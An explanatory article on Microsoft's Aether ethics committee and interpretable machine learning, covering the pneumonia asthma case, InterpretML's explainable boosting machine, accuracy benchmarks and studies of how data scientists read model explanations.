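# Microsoft's Aether Committee and intelligible machine learning: InterpretML, Error Analysis and the Responsible AI Toolbox

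## Readable models and the Aether Committee before 2019

Aether, which dates from 2016, is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on the ethics of artificial intelligence. It works through groups of specialists, one of which dealt with intelligibility, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its predictions. Many researchers call this interpretability. In 2020 Microsoft listed InterpretML and Error Terrain Analysis among the tools that Aether's groups had brought into use. InterpretML is a software library for building readable models and explaining unreadable ones. Error Terrain Analysis, the forerunner of Error Analysis, finds the kinds of cases in which a model fails unusually often. The research behind InterpretML is older than the committee and goes back to a 1990s hospital study in which the researchers decided against using their most accurate model on patients.

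### Models, features and explanations

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. A computer works out the procedure from past cases with known outcomes, and researchers then test it on cases they held back. For a patient with pneumonia, the features might include age, temperature and a history of asthma, and the prediction might be the probability of death.

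Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is easy to read because each feature has one weight. The model adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so a positive weight on fever means that fever raises the predicted risk. A neural network is harder to read because it passes the features through layers of simple units connected by adjustable weights. Even a small network has hundreds of these weights, and none of them stands for a medical fact.

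One response is to build a glass-box model, whose workings people can read directly. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a black-box explanation, which describes the model's behaviour from outside, usually by approximation. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for doing this.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. They may describe the original model poorly if it is strongly nonlinear near the case.

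SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, with an average prediction of 10%. Knowing only the patient's age moves the prediction to 16%, knowing only the blood pressure moves it to 12%, and knowing both moves it to 22%. Age adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. Blood pressure adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4. The shares sum to 12 points, the difference between 22% and the average. With dozens of features there are so many orders that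 programs often have to estimate the shares.

In *Explanation & Interpretability* (2020), Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research, generally recommends black-box explanation when somebody else trained the model or when a project requires a particular opaque model. He thinks people who train their own model should use a glass box, because the explanation is then exact and they can edit the model. He is recommending his own group's method, so some caution is warranted, but the distinction between exact and approximate explanations holds regardless.

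His method belongs to the family of generalized additive models, or GAMs, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed at Stanford in the late 1980s. A GAM replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a separate function of one feature x. The link function g converts a probability into log odds, the scale on which the contributions add up. For each patient, the model takes the value of the age curve at the patient's age, the value of the temperature curve at the patient's temperature and so on, and adds the results. An age curve can stay flat until 50, climb, and level off at 90, a shape that a single weight cannot represent. Because the terms are only added together, a reader can study them one at a time.

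### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a project at the University of Pittsburgh, with machine-learning researchers from Carnegie Mellon, aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment would save money and spare patients the risks of a hospital stay. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods. Their data covered 14,199 adults from a database of 78 American hospitals, with 46 features for each patient. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

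Cooper and colleagues mainly measured the death rate among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. When each model selected about 30% of the patients, this rate was below 1.5% for all eight models. Across the range examined, from 10% to 60% of patients, the models' rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that they would need hundreds of thousands of cases, on average, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model.

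*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the eight methods, which learned rules. A first program generated many if-then rules, such as one that put a patient at high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60. A second program chose a subset of the rules, and the researchers could make it weight a missed death much more heavily than a needless admission. The doctors on the project wanted 99% of the "low risk" patients to survive. With a missed death weighted 30 times as heavily, the rules met that standard and still labelled about 35% of the test patients low risk. The rule sets were long (204 rules on average in the 1997 comparison), but anyone could read a single rule and object to it.

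The famous objection concerned asthma. Neither of these two papers reports it, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, does. It says that on one of the pneumonia datasets, the system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana knew the work first-hand, since he had worked on the original study and co-wrote the 1997 paper.

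The pattern was real because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that made the prediction true.

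Both papers from the 1990s have a general form of this problem. Their data covered only hospital patients, so the researchers had to assume that a patient who was very likely to survive in hospital would also be very likely to survive at home. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption and explain that the ideal remedy, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. Ordinary testing could not have exposed this failure, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model that rated asthmatics as safe would have scored better on those patients. Someone with medical knowledge had to read the rule and recognize that it made no medical sense.

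According to Caruana and colleagues, this is why the project gave up its neural networks, its most accurate models. On one dataset a network had outperformed logistic regression with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On the dataset described above the advantage was only about 0.02. If the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried about what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe, and nobody would have known to check. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing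 one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with an improved GAM, which they call a GA2M. It adds terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. The GA2M is the direct predecessor of the explainable boosting machine in InterpretML. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of 10 pairs, out of a possible 1,035.

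The average patient has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. With everything else average, being under 50 subtracts roughly 0.27 from the score and lowers the risk to about 8%, while being 86 adds 0.35 and raises it to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the average patient's risk to at least 23%.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the last two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the first, earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph revealed a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, the database's code for "normal or not measured", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

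An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term does not distort the average prediction, because every term averages zero across the training patients. An expert who redraws it has to use medical judgement to set the size of the effect, because the data include no asthmatics whom doctors sent home. Whether the term needs correcting depends on what the model is for. Caruana remarks that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to asthmatics under the care they usually get. He also advises keeping troublesome features in the model during training. If the asthma column is removed before training, related features can absorb part of its effect, where it is much harder to spot.

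### Accuracy against intelligibility

The pneumonia project had apparently given up accuracy for safety. This matched a common belief in machine learning that readable models, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, are less accurate than opaque ones, such as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. (Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees into one prediction.) Caruana and colleagues tested that belief on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The second task had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 features. The AUC scores were as follows.

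| Method | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M came first on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. By 2020 Caruana was telling audiences that the trade-off is "often not true".

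The word "often" is about right. The comparison leaves out neural networks, although the pneumonia team had given one up. If that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, it would have scored around 0.86, the same as the GA2M. A tie would still be evidence against the trade-off, but weaker evidence than a win for the GA2M. Both tasks also use tables of clinical facts in which every column means something to a doctor, whereas a separate curve for each pixel of an X-ray would be uninformative.

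Caruana and colleagues offer less evidence that their models are intelligible than that they are accurate. Their readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrate it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. They interpret the graphs themselves and report no experiment in which doctors tried to use the graphs. They also warn against interpreting the curves causally. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance or might be an accident of the data.

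### The Aether Committee

All of this work predates Aether, but Eric Horvitz, a physician and computer scientist at Microsoft Research, connects the two. Caruana and colleagues thank him for help with the readmission study. Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, co-founded the committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, an undated page on Horvitz's website that gives 2017 as the committee's first year. Horvitz has chaired it. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", though Microsoft's later documents add "effects".

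Aether is an advisory body and does not run products. It drew its members from research, engineering, law and policy across the company, and it commissioned working groups on particular subjects. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) lists groups on sensitive uses of AI, fairness, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, engineering practice, and "intelligibility and explanation of AI reasoning and recommendations". The sensitive-uses group had the most direct influence on business. In 2017 it proposed criteria for which projects needed special review, such as a significant chance of physical injury or of harm to someone's legal position. The reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit some sales.

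Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a Microsoft researcher who studies how people interact with machine learning, was co-chairing the intelligibility group by May 2020, as Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI* (2020) reports. The group's job was to help the company make AI recommendations understandable, through policies as well as technical methods. Wortman Vaughan complained that people in the field were designing methods without first defining what they meant by intelligibility. Her colleague Hanna Wallach, who co-chaired the fairness group, illustrates the difficulty with a model that decides on loans. The model's equations may help a researcher find a bug, but they are useless to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused and what to change. By that standard, the pneumonia curves are intelligible to doctors and model builders, but it is unclear whether they would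 help a patient.

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, Aether's former chief counsel. The office took over several of the committee's functions, including the sensitive-uses reviews, and Aether concentrated on advice about new problems. Its experts have since studied pre-release versions of GPT-4 and of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in September 2026, counts more than 450 sensitive-uses reviews in the year to June 2026, so the process Aether started is still running. The report's foreword and key takeaways do not mention the committee.

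### Who built the tools

The main evidence for crediting Aether with InterpretML is a 2020 statement in which Microsoft describes the working groups as "points of organization, planning, engineering, and fielding" and lists four "tools fielded to date" as Data Sheets, Error Terrain Analysis, InterpretML and FairLearn. Fielding a tool means putting it into use, not necessarily inventing it or writing its code. The word "engineering" suggests that the groups did some building, and Aether had staff who could take part. Microsoft's *Data Documentation* page, for a project in the same area as Data Sheets, lists two people affiliated with Aether alongside several Microsoft researchers.

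The models behind InterpretML predate Aether. Caruana, Yin Lou and Johannes Gehrke published their first papers on them in 2012 and 2013, and the hospital studies followed in 2015, a year before Aether existed. Caruana's 2020 slides on InterpretML carry Microsoft Research branding and credit 20 collaborators, but do not mention Aether. The 2019 paper that introduced the library lists only Microsoft authors, but they could also have belonged to Aether, whose members were Microsoft employees. Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022) says more loosely that Aether "nurtured" numerous efforts. At most, the record shows that researchers at Microsoft and Cornell devised the method, and that Aether's groups helped to organise and release the resulting software.

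## InterpretML and the explainable boosting machine from 2019

In 2019 Microsoft released InterpretML, an open-source Python library that lets users run many explanation methods with one set of commands. It also contains the first implementation of the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe the EBM in *InterpretML* as a fast version of the GA2M from the hospital studies.

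### One interface for many methods

InterpretML's glass-box models include linear models, rule lists and EBMs. Its black-box methods include LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, which plots how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Nori and colleagues wrapped the original software for the established methods in a common interface modelled on scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. A data scientist can therefore switch methods with little new code and compare the results in the same dashboard.

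InterpretML's developers wanted comparison to be easy because the field was young and every method had weaknesses. In its release announcement, *Creating AI glass boxes*, Microsoft adds that data scientists can judge how far to trust an explanation by checking whether several methods agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both rely on altered copies of a case and can go wrong in the same way.

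The announcement credits researchers at Microsoft and does not mention Aether. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026), the page for an R version of the library, names Microsoft Research as the EBM's developer. The library is still in active development. piwheels' *interpret-core*, a release history that runs to May 2026, lists version 0.7.8 of 17 March 2026 as the latest.

### How an EBM learns

Like the GA2M, an EBM adds terms for some pairs of features to the GAM formula:

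g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the pairs that the algorithm selects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the link function g again gives log odds. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g leaves the value unchanged, so the terms add up to the predicted price.

An EBM builds its functions from thousands of very small decision trees, whereas traditional GAMs usually use splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The algorithm first divides each numerical feature into narrow bins, so every function has one value per bin and its graph looks like a staircase. It then gives every case the same starting score and improves the model by repeating four steps.

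1. For each case, it computes the residual, the difference between the outcome and the current prediction. A patient who died despite a predicted risk of 10% has a residual of 0.9, and a survivor with the same prediction has a residual of −0.1.
2. It fits a small tree to the residuals using one feature only, such as age. The tree might find that residuals are positive on average above 75, which means that the model underestimates the risk of older patients.
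3. It adds a small fraction of this correction to the age function. The fraction is the learning rate, and Nori and colleagues recommend 0.01.
4. It recomputes the residuals and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it starts again with the first.

Because the steps are so small, training can take up to ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). At the end, the algorithm adds all the age trees into a single age curve, which loses no information because those trees used only age. An ordinary boosted-tree model lets each tree combine several features, so its trees do not add up to a separate curve for each feature.

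The rotation and the low learning rate also deal with features that carry similar information, such as two temperature readings from the same day. If the steps were large, the first reading would explain most of the residuals and leave little for the second. Because each step is scaled by one hundredth, the algorithm updates on both readings thousands of times, so their order hardly matters and the effect is split between them. Later versions of the library relax the strict rotation. InterpretML's *Releases* describes settings for "greedy" stretches of training, in which the algorithm works on whichever feature would improve the model most.

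Bagging makes the curves more stable by training several copies of the model on different random samples of the training cases and averaging their curves. Averaging smooths out steps that depend on a few unusual cases, and the spread among the copies provides an error band around each curve.

The algorithm looks for pairs of features after it has learned the single-feature curves. There are often far too many pairs to train a term for each, so it screens them with a quick method called FAST, which Yin Lou, Caruana and colleagues published in 2013. For each pair, FAST cuts both features once, which sorts the cases into four groups, and measures how well the four group averages predict the remaining residuals. The algorithm then uses boosting to train a full term for each of the best pairs. It leaves out combinations of three or more features because a reader could not view them on a single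 heat map.

### From curves to a prediction

Once training is over, each function is simply a lookup table with one number per bin, so a prediction takes only lookups and addition.

Take an invented model of the risk of dying in hospital, with an intercept of −2.0. For one patient, the age table gives +0.6, the temperature table +0.3, the breathing-rate table +0.9, and the table for age and breathing rate together −0.1. The total is

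−2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.3

and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43. These five numbers are the whole calculation, so they are also a complete explanation of the prediction. Breathing rate contributed most.

The terms add up in log odds, however, so a reader who thinks in percentages can misjudge them. The +0.9 for breathing rate raises this patient's risk from 23% to 43%. If the patient's other terms were all zero, the same +0.9 would raise the risk from 12% to 25%.

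### Accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Nori and colleagues used AUC to compare the EBM with four other methods on five public datasets. The four included XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees.

| Dataset (cases) | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.870 | 0.864 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
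| Telecom churn (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.835 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| Credit fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.685 |

The EBM came first or tied for first on four of the five datasets, but this is weak evidence. Its lead of 0.02 over logistic regression on heart disease could easily be chance, because that dataset has only 303 patients. Every method ran with its default settings, which can be badly wrong for a particular dataset. On credit fraud, XGBoost scored 0.981 and LightGBM 0.685, although the two programs work in much the same way. The defaults may have lowered the EBM's scores too, since its developers had chosen them for speed.

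In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a much stronger test. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables of data. For most methods they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and they chose the EBM's range of settings with its developers. They ranked the methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win on ten datasets for every one it loses, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition.

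Other researchers keep adding methods to the ranking. *TabAbax* (2026), a report from November 2026, has results for 99 entries, among them these.

| Method | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 861 | 949 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,138 |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,336 |

With default settings, the EBM and XGBoost score almost the same, much as they did in 2019. Tuning adds 127 points to XGBoost but only 29 to the EBM, and the tuned EBM should beat the tuned XGBoost on about one dataset in three. The EBM is still far ahead of linear models, the main readable alternative in the table. But the top entry, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957 points and should beat the EBM on nearly every dataset. Most of the leaders are tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without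 further training. So on typical tables, readable models are now measurably less accurate than the best models, and Caruana's 2020 remark that the trade-off is "often not true" holds less well than it did then.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size. On average, the best method's error on a dataset was 21% lower than the tuned EBM's and 18% lower than the tuned XGBoost's. By this measure, the EBM is slightly behind the boosted trees that many companies use, and both are well behind the newest models. EBMs are also fast once trained. In the 2025 tests, a tuned EBM typically took 0.02 seconds to score 1,000 cases and a tuned XGBoost took 0.31 seconds, although the EBM took about twice as long to tune and train.

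### Two medical uses outside Microsoft

Two research groups with no Microsoft authors have tested EBMs on large medical datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used an American telephone survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. The EBM's AUC was 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. On the following year's survey, the EBM's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.8395, without retraining.

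In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained an EBM on stroke patients from an international trial and tested it on patients who joined the trial later. Its AUC was 0.794 both for death within six months and for death or dependency. Boosted trees scored 0.792 on both outcomes, and a neural network scored 0.789 on the first and 0.791 on the second.

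In these two cases, the EBM was readable with almost no loss in performance, but it also did little better than simpler statistical models. Logistic regression scored 0.8405 on the heart-attack survey, and a version of it with curves for age and blood pressure scored 0.794 on both stroke outcomes. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that often result from a heart-disease diagnosis (a record of angina and a chest scan), the scores of all ten of their models fell by about 0.05.

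Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to test LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining black-box models. They read the true importance of each feature directly from the EBM and checked whether the two methods recovered it. SHAP's ranking came close to the true one with 500 samples. LIME's did not with any number of samples, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. This supports Caruana's case for glass boxes, at least where people need to know exactly what a model does.

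### What the curves leave out

An EBM's curves describe the model exactly, but the model may have learned something misleading about the world. The asthma pattern is the best-known case, and age is another. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk drops sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability, Then What?* that the few patients of that age may be outliers, or that people who live that long may be unusually hardy. The curve looks the same either way, and they say that finding the true effect of age would take causal experiments and analysis.

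Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose two blood tests always rise and fall together, and high values on both add 1 point to a patient's score. One model might give each test 0.5 points, another might give 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and a third might give them 1.5 and −0.5. All three make identical predictions. Someone who reads the third model would wrongly conclude that a high value on the second test protects the patient. Training in rotation makes an even split more likely, but that split is also a product of the algorithm and doesn't show which test matters medically.

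Some bumps in a curve are noise. The error bands from bagging help identify them, but reliable bands require many retrained copies of the model. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, propose a method that requires less computation. They change the boosting procedure so that it averages the trees instead of summing them, and they prove that the resulting predictions have a known error distribution for large samples. Even a perfect error band would show only how far sampling error could have moved the curve, and would not correct for confounding, such as the extra care that asthmatics received.

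### Editing the curves

Wang and colleagues offer a more direct remedy in GAM Changer, a program that works with InterpretML and lets people redraw an EBM's curves. The team included Caruana, Nori, two physicians and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who was co-chairing Aether's intelligibility group in 2020. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, delete its effect or force it to rise steadily. The program immediately shows how the edit changes accuracy, overall and for subgroups, and keeps a history so users can undo any change.

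One of the physicians used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 young patients. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Many of the very low blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the physician raised the risk for them too, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case.

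As with asthma, past data cannot fully check these edits. When the team removed the drop in pneumonia risk after age 100, measured accuracy fell by 0.0004, but that is not evidence against the edit if the old data reflect special care or a few outliers. Being able to edit a model also lets people make bad edits. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists the program and a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The model rated people with almost no debt as slightly riskier than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have no experience with loans, but two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One did not want a model to penalize people for having no debt. The other worried that users could add whatever relationships they liked.

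Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how much editing an EBM can improve its fairness. With a single risk threshold for everyone, their model detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. Averaged over five runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, which they attribute to other features that partly stand in for sex. When they also adjusted the intercept separately for women and men, the gap shrank to 1.0 point. However, the standard remedy, using a different threshold for each sex, reduced it to 1.3 points. This also works for black boxes such as XGBoost, whose gap fell to 1.1 points. Editing did not make the model fairer than the standard remedy did, but it left a record of exactly what had changed.

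### Language models as readers

A model with hundreds of terms has more curves than most people will study, so researchers have tried using language models to interpret them. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted each EBM graph to text and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. In the pneumonia model, it identified a drop in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and suggested that those patients might have received more aggressive care. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful.

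Liu and Yang ran a more demanding test in November 2026 with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on the stroke data, including two EBMs, and made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw each, such as a reversed effect of age. GPT-6 Astra had access only to the predictions and was not told which models had flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 18 on EBMs. It also found every flaw in the neural networks, so a capable auditor can catch large errors of this kind without a glass box. A script Liu and Yang wrote specifically for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

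False alarms were the main weakness, and EBMs produced the most. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems per EBM, against 1.5 per logistic regression, because EBMs' staircase-shaped curves have many small jumps. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the jump was real but too small to matter. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Most of these relationships were therefore probably noise, and a reader who finds one in a curve needs to test it on new data before believing it.

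## Studies of how data scientists use the explanations from 2020

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could read an EBM's curves and act on them, and found that most trusted the plots without fully understanding them. Three of the six authors, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, had helped develop InterpretML. Two others, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, co-chaired Aether working groups. The developers presumably hoped for a better result, which makes the findings more credible.

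### Six problems in a census table

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. They picked out six common problems and built them into a task. The data came from the 1994 American census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model with a short tutorial. Six used InterpretML and five used SHAP.

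| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, in place of the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate types of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education listed twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
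| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four crude groups | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. The two problems that most participants found didn't require them to spot anything odd in a plot. For the other four, the eleven participants made 11 of a possible 44 finds. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

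The false ages show how this happened. All the altered records belonged to high earners, so the model learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to earn more than $50,000, and the plots had a sharp spike at that age. The spike was the same kind of clue as the asthma rule in the pneumonia study. One InterpretML user noticed it and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user reported complete confidence after checking the age pattern with a separate statistical test, which agreed with the plot. But the test used the same faulty data, so it was almost certain to agree.

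Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular, but two others made little use of them. One of the two complained that InterpretML offered a visualization but no interpretation.

### The survey of 197 data scientists

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. Each person saw plots from either InterpretML or SHAP. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Anyone judging the explanations by their content should have found the rearranged plots strange.

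The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not make them rate it as less ready for deployment. Few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, 18% rated the model's readiness low, 14% were neutral and about two-thirds rated it high. Many relied on intuition or the accuracy figures. One person who saw rearranged SHAP plots came up with a story about an educated, married man in full-time work and concluded that the model made sense.

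Few people could say what the plots measured. Every plot had an axis for a score, which in InterpretML is the feature's contribution in log odds. Only 5.6% of people accurately described this axis on the plots of single predictions, and 1.9% on each of the other two kinds of plot. Around half did not understand the axis at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. This was a strict test, since a person can see which feature matters most without knowing the units. But someone who mistakes a contribution for a prediction will badly misread an EBM.

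InterpretML users answered more multiple-choice questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the plots were rearranged. Kaur and colleagues see this as an argument for GAMs.

The paper acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The InterpretML plots described a GAM, while the SHAP plots described a boosted-tree model from LightGBM, because computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), but the difference between the groups could come from the models or the design of the plots rather than the explanation methods. This matters less for someone choosing between the two packages, since the model and the plots come together.

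The study was also limited to one tabular dataset and one session per person, and survey participants saw static images they could not explore. More importantly, everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the study could not show whether the plots left people better or worse off than no explanation would have.

### A control group in 2024

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a control group. This time none of the authors worked at Microsoft. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, with the false ages and the duplicated education feature, and asked five multiple-choice questions. The control group had a boosted-tree model and had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted. The others received EBM plots, SHAP plots or one of two interactive tools. Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, part of its open-source Responsible AI Toolbox,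 displayed an EBM, and Google's What-If Tool used SHAP.

| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| EBM plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People given ready-made explanations scored barely higher, but they were probably not guessing. Many chose wrong options that the researchers had written to match the most eye-catching part of a plot or a common belief about income. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The interactive tools took more effort to use than the plain plots but didn't lead to better answers. The advantage of InterpretML over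 SHAP had also disappeared, although a study with groups of about 24 people could easily miss a modest difference.

The experiment compares people who received finished plots with people who had to work for them, so it doesn't show that people do better without explanations. The control group could click on hints, which gave them code for some explanations and, for at least one question, the plot itself. They used 3.1 of the five hints on average, against 1.4 in the EBM group. They also wrote more code and spent about five times as long on the questions, roughly 20 minutes against four. People with an EBM might do just as well if they spent that long.

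### Whether a transparent model helps people notice errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people who use its predictions, but didn't build it, catch its mistakes. All five authors, including Wallach, worked at Microsoft Research. The final version, from 2021, covers four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

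In the first experiment, the people who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, against $206,000 or more in the other groups. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model greatly overpriced one apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights overloaded people with information, so they might have overlooked how odd the apartment was. In the third experiment, everyone gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

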